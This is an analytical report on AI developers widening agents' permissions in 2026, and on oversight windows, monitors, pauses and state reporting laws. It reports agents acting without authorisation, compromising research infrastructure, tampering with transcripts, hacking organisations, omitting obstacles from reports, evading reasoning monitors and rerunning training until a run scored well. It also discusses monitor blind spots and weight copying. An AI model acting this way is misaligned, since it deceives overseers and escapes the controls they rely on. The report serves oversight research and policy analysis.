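Outsiders can only partly tell how quickly AI companies are widening agents' permissions and reducing human review. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR used non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to examine the agents running inside those companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could have made such deployments very hard to shut down.

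This suggests that some agents could reach computing power without a person approving each use, either because someone had granted them access or because security was too weak to stop them. The executive summary doesn't list the agents' credentials or say which actions needed approval. METR also let companies redact details about themselves, and it avoided inviting comparisons between them because it wanted to protect its relationships with them. Its public findings therefore can't show which developer gives its agents the widest permissions.

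Developers' own statements fill in some of the picture. The steps in the table below are this report's estimates.

| Action | What is known | Likely step |
|---|---|---|
| Editing files and running commands | Almost all of Anthropic's staff use auto mode, according to Willison | 3 |
| Changing shared code | Anthropic's automated reviewer reads every change, while engineers direct and review Claude's work | 2 or 3 |
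| Repairing live training jobs | An engineer at Anthropic gave Claude access to a cluster during one incident | 2 or 3, in that incident |
| Scaling, pausing or deploying a system | OpenAI says that people decide | 1 or 2 |

Agents seem to have more freedom in everyday programming than in decisions about what to build or release. None of these statements covers how large a training run an agent may start by itself, or whether it can copy model weights. Details of those two permissions would be better evidence about broad control than everything else in the table.

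### Adoption in the wider economy

Programmers have taken up AI agents quickly. Anthropic reports that on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, the share of projects with signs of coding agents more than doubled after late 2025. In a 2026 survey cited by He et al., over 70% of developers used AI every day. Some employers now require employees to use AI. Shopify expects every employee to use it effectively, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who wouldn't adopt it.

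In early 2026, software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's public interface for developers, according to the company's autonomy study. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. About 73% of all actions seemed to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible.

The study also gives some idea of whether people restrict agents where mistakes are dangerous. Anthropic had Claude rate groups of similar actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Agents that sent meeting reminders scored 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy. Agents that moved sodium and other reactive chemicals in laboratories scored 4.8 for risk but only 2.9 for autonomy, meaning they mostly followed explicit instructions. Installing software fixes on live websites scored 3.6 for risk and 4.8 for autonomy.

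This pattern fits the view that people withhold risky permissions for longer, but it is weak evidence because Anthropic couldn't tell real actions from simulated ones, and these groups are extreme cases. People were involved in 67% of actions on complex tasks, compared with 87% on very simple ones. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so difficult work may push people to give agents more freedom even when that work is riskier.

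### Why AI companies may move faster than factories did

Narayanan and Kapoor use the electric motor as an example of slow adoption. American factories could buy electric motors starting in the 1880s but didn't get most of their power from them until around 1920. In a steam-powered factory, a single engine turned a system of shafts and belts that drove all the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with one large motor and kept the shafts, which gained them little. The larger gains came when they redesigned their factories to give each machine its own motor.

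He and colleagues make a similar comparison with the computers that businesses bought between the 1970s and 1990s, which raised productivity only after firms changed their workflows and trained their staff. The company they studied followed the same pattern in about ten months instead of decades. Its gains were small at first and grew as developers learned to use the tools, and it also redesigned its review process.

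The change could be even faster inside an AI company, because the workflow is mostly software. The company doesn't have to pay for a new building, and agents can do much of the reorganisation themselves, for example by writing tests or updating old tools.

Old systems could still cause delays. The small gain in the business software company's older repositories suggests that agents are less effective on code that has built up over many years, although those repositories also used older technology. An AI developer's cluster software and training pipelines may be newer, but they are large and specialised, and an agent can do more damage in them than in a new web service.

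For routine programming, the evidence clearly suggests that permissions widen quickly. Heavy users gave agents much more freedom within five months, one vendor changed the default for most of its plans in a day, and one company shifted much of its code review to AI in less than a year. If agents became able to do a month of research work in February 2028, and an AI developer took ten months to adjust, the agents could have wide permissions for most of this work by December 2028. The delay could be shorter, because companies can loosen their rules as agents improve instead of waiting for them to reach a particular level.

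The case for a longer lag depends on large training runs, access to model weights and public releases. OpenAI still leaves decisions to scale and deploy to people, and agents seem to have less autonomy in at least some dangerous work elsewhere. But nobody has published a record of how permissions for these actions change over time, so we can't tell whether they are widening slowly or hardly at all. Experience with code review is a reason not to assume that permissions will stay narrow. At the company He and colleagues studied, nearly nine in ten changes went through human review until it became too slow.

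## What incidents and security rules have done to the pace

OpenAI and Anthropic each took back permissions more than once in 2026, usually after agents had acted without authorisation. OpenAI paused training twice, for 14 and 11 days. Each time, it resumed work under tighter rules, and its researchers were soon using agents more than before.

These cases only partly support the view that developers and governments will set the pace. Agents' access fell after serious incidents, but most of the restrictions were too brief or too narrow to delay broad control by more than a few weeks.

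### What OpenAI withdrew over the summer

In the earliest case, OpenAI gave a limited group of its staff a model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model took actions its users had not permitted, so the company suspended internal use. It then wrote new tests from these failures, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour.

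OpenAI restored limited access several weeks before 20 July but did not publish the dates of the suspension. It deliberately made the first version of the safeguards strict, and has since adjusted them to interrupt the model less often.

OpenAI published that account on 20 July. The same day, it shut down the service that gave models their containers for training, because it had found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure during the attack on Hugging Face. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the agents had begun misbehaving at least a week earlier. The attack started in an evaluation, and OpenAI's monitoring had concentrated on internal deployment and the largest training runs.

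OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what followed. The company stopped its frontier models from running code in its research clusters or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided for each kind of work whether that work could safely resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI later reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Other research and product work continued, according to Fortune (2026).

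Some of the new rules outlasted the pause. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. If the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

On 7 August, OpenAI also required its Astra model to run in more secure research environments, because preliminary evidence suggested that the model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that a significant number of Astra and cyber-related workloads were still paused on 18 August. This restriction is some of the best evidence that developers make choices about risk, because OpenAI reduced the model's access in response to signs that it was more capable.

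### Further restrictions in the autumn

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, it had teams of agents test its defences, repaired the weaknesses they found, and cut models off from the internet.

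Early reports, such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, linked the pause to a different set of incidents, in which agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, OpenAI said it expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed frontier training three weeks earlier. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

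By November, OpenAI also had a faster way to stop its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* describes a central service that gives every research task an identifier. The software that runs a model must get permission from this service before the model can produce any output. If staff or an automated monitor stops a task, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If the service fails, no model covered by it can run. Any task in which a model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety case.

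OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days later. The new model's system card, which Mowshowitz quotes, states that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI may have corrected the fault in GPT-6.1, but these results don't suggest that the extra weeks produced a safer model overall.

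Anthropic's restrictions also followed incidents. On 30 July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, it announced that Claude had hacked three organisations (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

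Anthropic's November delay went further, because no incident prompted it. The company moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its safety progress by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse, and temporarily limited its own staff's use of one frontier model, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). UA.News reports that dozens of engineers moved from improving models' abilities to work on safety, security and monitoring, and that more than 100 other employees were following.

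Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. But it also notes that Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its public share sale. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so the delay is probably real. Anthropic also kept the delay in place after OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, which is some evidence that it could maintain the restriction under competition. However, Anthropic had released two new models of its own on 9 November, so it was under little pressure to end the delay.

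The table shows how the main restrictions stood in early December 2026.

| Restriction | Trigger | Access withdrawn | Duration | What replaced it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model, first half of 2026 | Unauthorised actions | Internal use | Unpublished | Limited use, with monitoring of whole sessions | Limited access restored before 20 July |
| OpenAI's training containers, 20 July | Agents compromised research infrastructure | Running code during training | Brief for some work, weeks for the rest | Stronger isolation and fewer privileges | Service restored with tighter limits |
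| OpenAI's summer training pause | The same attack | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; largest run held until 28 August | Wider monitoring | Training resumed |
| OpenAI's Astra models, 7 August | Signs of dangerous cyber ability | Use in ordinary research environments | No end date | High-security environments | Apparently still in force |
| Anthropic's tests and training, summer | Claude hacked three organisations | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the environments | Unclear | Unclear for the evaluations |
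| OpenAI's frontier models, September | A research model reached the internet | Reinforcement learning and internal use | 11 days | No internet access; later, Control Room | Resumed on 1 October |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | Poor results on staying within its authority | Public release | Permanent | GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November | Replaced |
| Anthropic's next model, November | No incident | Pre-training | At least six weeks | More safety staff and isolated clusters | Still in force |

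### Where the computing went

Pausing one kind of work doesn't necessarily slow research, because the company can use the chips for something else. OpenAI reported that in the week after the restriction of 7 August, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2%, while the amount for other models rose 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out how the computing was divided. If Astra-class models had *A* before the restriction and other models had *O*, then 0.172 × *O* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*. *O* was therefore about 2.9 times *A*, and Astra-class models had about a quarter of the total. The table gives the result per 100 units of computing.

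| | Before the restriction | The following week |
|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 25.5 | 10.4 |
| Other models | 74.5 | 87.3 |
| Total | 100 | 97.7 |

OpenAI lost the use of more than half of Astra's computing but only about 2% of the total. Researchers also told the company that they had found other uses for the chips.

How much research slowed depends on how much work on other models contributed. If an hour of computing on another model advanced research as much as an hour on Astra, the loss was about 2%. If it advanced research half as much, the loss was about 14%. If only work on Astra counted, the loss was the full 59%. OpenAI's figures don't show which estimate is closest, because they measure how many chips each group of models used, not what researchers learned.

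The figures also cover only one week and only reinforcement learning. Most of Astra's computing between 20 July and 6 August went to testing safeguards, so the fall on 7 August started from an unusual level and doesn't show how much ordinary research on Astra the company gave up over the summer.

The July shutdown had a larger effect on total computing because it removed a shared service instead of restricting one class of models. Computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted to the new limits. A restriction slows research most when it also covers the work that researchers would switch to.

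This matters for the choice between two ways of slowing AI that Amodei has discussed: limiting computing for research, and blocking new models until they have adequate safeguards. CyberScoop reports that he prefers the second because it rewards companies for making their technology safer. OpenAI's data suggest that blocking one model would slow research less than the lost computing implies. Anthropic's delay has the same limitation, since its smaller-scale research continues and makes up for part of the lost time. But if the aim is to keep a dangerous model away from a cluster until the model is safer, it doesn't matter that researchers use the chips for something else, and some of that computing could go to safety research.

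### Whether the brakes change the date

The incidents show that developers can stop agents when they choose to, and will sometimes accept expense or delay to do so. OpenAI said its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It is also getting faster at stopping its agents. In July it took at least a week to realise that its own agents were responsible for an attack, but in September its monitor caught the problem, according to The Insider.

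But access usually returned within weeks, and use of agents then rose further. Kahn notes that experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached a record in mid-August, shortly after the summer's restrictions, although the company's computing had also grown. Agents' running time more than doubled between mid-August and October, despite the September pause. Most of this was probably researchers using coding agents, which the summer pause in training hardly affected, so the increase doesn't mean OpenAI had dropped its new rules.

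Agents regained much of their freedom to act without approval, but they lost internet access and some standing privileges, and automated monitors watched more of their work. Approval under a safety case covers a whole task, so an agent can still take thousands of steps before anyone reviews them. Such an agent is still at step 3 of the four-step scale. The restrictions have reduced the danger of broad control more than its likelihood.

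The pauses themselves were too short to change the forecasts much. OpenAI's two training pauses add up to 25 days, or about 14% of the second half of 2026. Suppose agents would reach an 80% time horizon of one month in February 2028 without pauses. If every developer stopped all progress for 14% of the time from December 2026 onward, the remaining 14 months of progress would take just over 16, moving the date to April 2028. To delay it until January 2030, developers would have to stop for more than 60% of the time.

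Lasting rules could cause more delay than pauses. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, so the same chips could do about 17% less of that work. If OpenAI's computing grows 2.6-fold a year, as Kwa's model assumes, making up the difference would take about ten weeks of growth, nearly three times as long as its two pauses combined. The true delay would be shorter because the extra cost applies only to work that OpenAI monitors.

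Companies also have reasons to keep their pauses short. Axios reported that at the August briefing on OpenAI's new safeguards, Pachocki described "an incredible feeling of urgency" to advance the field and to prepare for similar development elsewhere. OpenAI ended both pauses after strengthening its security, as it had promised, but neither pause shows how long the company would wait if repairs took six months while a rival continued training.

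## How long people would have to notice and respond

A pause only helps if it starts in time. The oversight window is the time in which people can still detect a problem with agents' control of research, decide what to do and make that decision effective. To be long enough, it has to cover the sum of three delays:

1. Detection lasts from the start of the problem until someone who could respond knows about it.
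2. Decision lasts until the developer or government has chosen a response.
3. Effective action lasts until the response has stopped the problem and repaired the damage.

At OpenAI in July, detection took at least a week. The company then quickly shut down its container service, but it needed weeks to make all of its training safe enough to resume. Its 30-minute limit for checking serious alarms and its Control Room system should shorten the two delays after detection. Neither helps until a person or a monitor raises the alarm, so detection could easily take longer than everything else.

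Stopping agents also doesn't undo what they have done. If they corrupted the data for a large training run, the developer might have to repeat three months of training. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency shut-offs and rollbacks, which return a system to an earlier state, may not work when agents take irreversible actions. For example, shutting down an agent that has copied model weights to an outside server doesn't delete the copy.

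*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that human review works only if the reviewer has good evidence, enough time to study it, and both the authority and the ability to change what happens. If any of these is missing, the delay before a response can last indefinitely. For example, an engineer on a night shift who spots a suspicious run but isn't allowed to stop it has to wait for someone who is.

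### When alarms pile up

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that developers measure their "time-to-review-and-patch", how long people take to review and fix a problem after an AI monitor has correctly flagged it. The paper argues that even a couple of hours could matter, because agents work much faster than people and could use that time to influence, for example, other research or the systems that evaluate them.

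An average response time can be misleading, because alarms may arrive all at once. Suppose a team can handle 12 alarms a day and normally gets 10. If 100 extra alarms arrive one morning, the team can handle only two of them a day, so it needs 50 days to clear the backlog. A team that could handle 24 a day would need about a week. Handling the most serious alarms first would help, if the monitor ranked them correctly.

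When human review is slow, developers have a reason to let AI systems respond directly, for example by cancelling jobs. This seems sensible when a mistaken response would waste only a little computing. It is riskier when the response changes a training run or a monitor, because the AI systems would then control part of what is meant to restrain them.

### The oversight gap

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues describe an oversight gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. They distinguish both from oversight capacity, which is the expertise, staff and tools that a developer could use for oversight. For example, ten engineers who could find a flaw in a training pipeline don't narrow the gap if their manager tells them to skip reviews to save time.

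Automation can narrow the gap. Agents can free researchers to spend more time on oversight. Agents also leave detailed logs, which make their work easier to audit than a person's, and monitors can watch them continuously, which human employees would not accept. Chan and colleagues compare automation to higher-level programming languages, which let people write more complex software that still does roughly what they intended.

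It can also widen the gap. Agents produce more code and experiments for people to check, and the results may be harder to understand. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model could be a much larger improvement on the last.

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking automation and its effects. The table lists those that bear most directly on the gap.

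| Metric | What developers would record | What it helps measure |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment evaluations | How models misbehave in tests, such as by sabotaging work | Oversight needed |
| Subversion incidents | Attempts by AI systems to undermine real research, and their severity | Oversight needed |
| Permission lists | Which actions agents may take without human review | Oversight needed |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent reviewing AI-generated work | Oversight achieved |
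| Surveys on major decisions | How AI took part, and how people checked it | Both |
| Defect retrospectives | Faults in AI-generated work, grouped by how people had reviewed it | Both |
| Oversight red-teaming | The share of deliberate sabotage that the safeguards catch in a test | Oversight capacity |

Nobody can calculate the gap by subtracting one row from another, because hours of review and attempts at sabotage have no common unit. People also disagree about how much delay or expense better oversight is worth. Chan and colleagues therefore look at whether the need for oversight is rising or falling, rather than try to set its correct level.

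Defect retrospectives are probably the most useful of these metrics for estimating the window, because they also record how long each fault went unnoticed. If faults in unreviewed code took 40 days to surface and faults in reviewed code took two, a developer would know roughly how much longer faults go unnoticed when it skips review. But a retrospective includes only the faults that someone eventually found, and experts can disagree about what counts as a fault in a scientific analysis.

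The gap may be widening, judging by some of the public data. OpenAI reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September, as the company hired people and moved existing researchers to this work. Agents' running time per researcher rose elevenfold between May and October. The comparison is loose, because safety researchers do much more than review agents' work, and some agents were presumably helping them. Still, people working on safety would have to become far more productive to keep up with such growth.

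Most of the metrics also lag behind events. Chan and colleagues warn that by the time the numbers look worrying, there may be much less time left to intervene. Counts of subversion could be especially misleading, since they miss any agent that successfully hides what it did.

### How much agents could improve during a delay

If people respond slowly enough, the agents they are responding to may already have been replaced. The table, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, shows how many times longer the tasks that agents can complete would become during a delay if time horizons kept doubling at a steady rate. The seven-month and four-month doubling times are close to estimates for the early and recent parts of METR's series, and the two-month doubling time would be twice as fast as the four-month one.

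| Doubling time | One-month delay | Three-month delay | One-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 4 months | 1.2 times | 1.7 times | 8 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 64 times |

Suppose a government starts writing a rule when the best agents have an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours, METR's value for March 2026, and the rule takes effect a year later. By then the horizon would be about 10 hours if it doubled every seven months, about 25 hours (three working days) if it doubled every four months, and about 200 hours (five weeks of full-time work) if it doubled every two months.

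Fast progress in agents' skills matters a lot for a rule that lets agents work alone on tasks of up to a day, because the people who set that limit had particular agents in mind. It matters less for a rule requiring a person to approve every training run above a certain size, since that limit doesn't depend on how skilled the agents are. Governments that expect fast progress therefore have a reason to regulate permissions directly.

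In a single incident, the growth in agents' abilities matters far less than how much work they do before people respond. At the four-month rate, horizons grow by only about 4% in a week. But at OpenAI's October average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, a week's delay would allow about 40 workdays of agent activity for every researcher.

### How much work people could review

Review also takes more of people's time as agents do more work. Suppose, for illustration, that people can review work ten times faster than agents produce it. In August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, so reviewing everything would have taken 31% of each person's workday. At ten agent-workdays per human workday, it would take the whole day.

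OpenAI's October figure converts to about eight agent-workdays, which would take 80% of the day to review. If running time had kept growing as it did between August and October, it would have passed ten agent-workdays during November, and reviewing them would have taken more than the whole day. This result depends heavily on the assumed speed of review.

| Agent-workdays per human workday | Review at 3 times agents' speed | Review at 10 times | Review at 30 times |
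|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (August 2026) | 103% of the day | 31% | 10% |
| 8 (October 2026, approximate) | 267% | 80% | 27% |
| 10 | 333% | 100% | 33% |

Ten times as fast may be too optimistic for difficult research. According to AI as Normal Technology, the team that gave agents the questions from two unpublished papers spent over 100 hours analysing the logs. The two runs lasted up to six days each, or at most 288 hours in total, so the analysis was less than three times as fast as the agents. But the team was trying to understand why the agents had failed, which takes longer than checking routine work. Some agent time also needs almost no review, such as a night spent monitoring a training run that is going well.

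Reviewers could go much faster by reading only the finished work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that this doesn't reliably catch agents' errors, and that people need to supervise agents during the work. For example, someone who read only GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up of its work for Epoch AI would not have known that the model had repeated training runs until one scored well by chance.

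Sampling is another way to save time, and it works well for common faults. If people review a random tenth of agents' tasks and a fault occurs in 20 tasks, they have an 88% chance of seeing it at least once. If it occurs only once, they have a 10% chance. Sampling is therefore a poor defence against the most serious failures, such as an agent copying a set of weights, which it needs to do only once.

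A developer could also appear to review everything while its reviewers paid less and less attention. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "oversight saturation". Reviewers trust automated work too readily and approve requests by reflex when they are tired. The paper warns that this can go on for a long time before a failure gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that review still works.

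Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to threaten human oversight well before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand. The calculations above support this, since an expert could understand every change an agent makes and still not have enough hours to read them all.

### Whether AI reviewers could keep up

People don't have to do all the reviewing, because a developer can run more monitors whenever it runs more agents. Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи* reports that monitoring can use about 20% as much computing power as the work it checks. If that ratio held, a developer could double the number of agents it runs without monitoring taking a larger share of its computing power.

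Monitors could greatly reduce the time people spend checking agents' work. If they flagged 1% of agents' running time at OpenAI's October level, each researcher would have about 38 minutes of agent activity to check per day. Reviewing it at ten times the agents' speed would take about four minutes. With ten times as much agent work, it would take about 40 minutes. This is a strong argument against using the share of work that people read as a measure of safety.

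Published results vary widely on how much the monitors catch. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code caught 89% of disguised dangerous commands, but the company's automated code reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents. Neither result measures how well AI reviewers would detect a subtle error in a frontier training run.

A monitor that catches a constant share of dangerous actions misses more of them as agents do more. Suppose a monitor catches 89% of dangerous actions and the number of such actions grows elevenfold, as running time per researcher did at OpenAI between May and October. The monitor would then miss 11 times as many, and it would have to catch 99% to miss no more than before. Better-behaved agents could reduce the number missed by taking fewer dangerous actions, but adding more copies of the same monitor would not reduce it.

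More capable models can also be harder to monitor, as OpenAI acknowledges. According to Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, Pachocki worries about monitors that read a model's written reasoning, partly because advanced models can manipulate that reasoning or complete tasks without writing down anything useful. Separately, CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that outside reviewers found OpenAI's monitoring coverage incomplete in summer 2026.

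An AI reviewer shortens the detection delay in the oversight window, but someone with authority still has to make sure the problems it finds get fixed. The agents that wrote the two rejected papers, for example, mostly responded to their AI reviewers by adding caveats.

Oversight red-teaming would give better evidence than any of these results. A developer would instruct an AI system to sabotage experiments or insert hidden flaws in a copy of the developer's research environment, then count how many attempts the safeguards caught. Chan and colleagues note that this wouldn't show how often agents attempt sabotage on their own, and that a test environment may differ from the real one. It would at least show which kinds of sabotage the monitors miss.

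### Whether developers could take access back

A developer can revoke an agent's credentials in minutes, but by then its researchers may depend on the agent. In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing, to keep coding agents for three months. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the survey had 101 respondents. If their answers are accurate, withdrawing the agents for three months would harm research about as much as losing 40% of the team's staff.

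In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with OpenAI's newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model, according to Infobae. The comparison resembles OpenAI's definition of "High" self-improvement ability, which is a model as useful as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The result suggests that researchers would also strongly resist going back to models from two years ago. Nobody asked them about going back to the previous model, which would be a more likely response to a safety problem and presumably a much smaller loss.

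The more useful agents become, the more output a developer loses by withdrawing them. If agents make a team 1.7 times as productive, roughly what the headcount answer implies, removing them cuts its output by about 40%. The loss is 67% if they make the team three times as productive, and 90% if they make it ten times as productive. A developer that waits to see whether a problem gets worse may therefore face a harder decision later, even if the agents' permissions haven't changed.

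OpenAI's office hours and one of its main help channels have also grown quieter, and the company doesn't know of any shift to another channel run by people. If researchers lost their agents tomorrow, they would take many of their questions back to colleagues who now have other jobs. The company could restart office hours within days, but its staff would need much longer to regain lost knowledge of its code.

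The survey is good evidence that OpenAI's researchers value their agents, but weaker evidence that the company couldn't do without them. Its questions were hypothetical, and people who actually had to choose which colleagues to lose might answer differently. A developer could learn more by taking agents away from one team for a week and recording which work stopped. OpenAI's pauses don't provide that test, because the summer one hardly affected researchers' coding agents.

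A developer can also usually remove some of its agents' access without removing all of it. It could stop agents from launching large training runs or copying weights while letting them write code and answer questions. In October, OpenAI's agents finished only 35% of run launches without help, so requiring a person to approve the large ones would probably slow research only a little today. If agents become reliable at that work and researchers build their schedules around overnight launches, restoring the requirement will slow research much more.

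## What outsiders can see and require

A government that wanted developers to restore human approval would have to know they had dropped it. The EU's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois require developers to give regulators some information about the risks of internal deployment. But none of the state laws requires a list of what agents may do without approval, and a report can reach regulators months after a company starts using a new model.

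### What the laws require

The three state laws follow the same template, placing most of their duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the first, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a company "deploys" a model only when it makes the model available to a third party. It must therefore publish a transparency report when it releases a model, but not when its own researchers start using one.

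Under a separate rule, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. Catastrophic risk here means, roughly, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident, for example by evading its developer's control. The company can choose another "reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public-records requests.

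The company must also publish a framework that describes how it manages these risks, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If it breaks its framework, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives California an indirect way to enforce limits on permissions. If a company promised in its framework that a person would approve every large training run, it would break the law by letting agents skip the approval. But companies write their own frameworks and can change them, as long as they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. Even for the smallest company these rules cover, the maximum penalty per violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue.

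New York's similar Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in its final form on 1 January 2027 and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies must send this office summaries of the risk from internal use of their models every three months, or on a schedule they agree with the office, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Companies must also report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

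Illinois is the only one of the three states to require a yearly independent audit, starting in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An engrossed version of the bill, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted copies of what the company publishes. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The company may ban note-taking and make the auditor read documents on its premises. It then has 30 days to publish the auditor's report, with redactions.

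European law is less clear. Whether the AI Act covers internal deployment "remains an open question", according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025). The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, including for their own use, but it exempts systems built solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system enters service.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) argue that neither exemption should protect a company that uses agents to develop commercial models. They think the Act would cover most models in internal use, because it treats a model as placed on the market once the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A company usually does this when it gives a model tools and access to the company's infrastructure.

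The EU's code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act. Pistillo notes that it lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. Companies that sign the code must write a detailed Model Report when they place a model on the market. For models used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly a high-level description of the company's safety processes.

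| Rules | Internal deployment covered? | Routine reports | Deadline for serious incidents | Main recipient | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Summary of internal-use risk every three months, or on the company's own reasonable schedule | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Yes | The same summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 |
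| Illinois, SB 315 | Yes | The same summary every three months, or on an agreed schedule; yearly audit | 72 hours | State emergency agency; the attorney general also receives incident reports | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Probably, but disputed | High-level framework; Model Report when a model reaches the market | Depends on the incident | EU AI Office | August 2025 |

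All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What companies could leave out

The states define a critical safety incident narrowly. Under the California Legislature's text, the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. An agent could copy model weights to an outside server without creating a duty to report if nobody was hurt. The definition also covers catastrophes that have already happened and models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

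Under this definition, OpenAI would have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face only if it counted as deception, because it caused no known injuries. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents tried to tamper with their own transcripts, which might qualify. If it did, and the reporting period began when OpenAI discovered its agents' role on 20 July, California's deadline would have been 4 August. A 72-hour rule would have required a report by 23 July.

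California requires a routine summary of "any assessment", so a company that hasn't assessed a new use of its agents may have nothing to summarise. The framework must explain how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but Kwon and Casper point out that neither California nor New York defines the word. It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use, or how much the company relies on the results.

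Companies also decide for themselves which changes to a model are large enough to disclose. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, when an engineer approves each job the model runs on the cluster. In February the company lets the model start small jobs without approval, and in March most of the large ones. The model now has broad control, but the company could treat each step as too minor to report.

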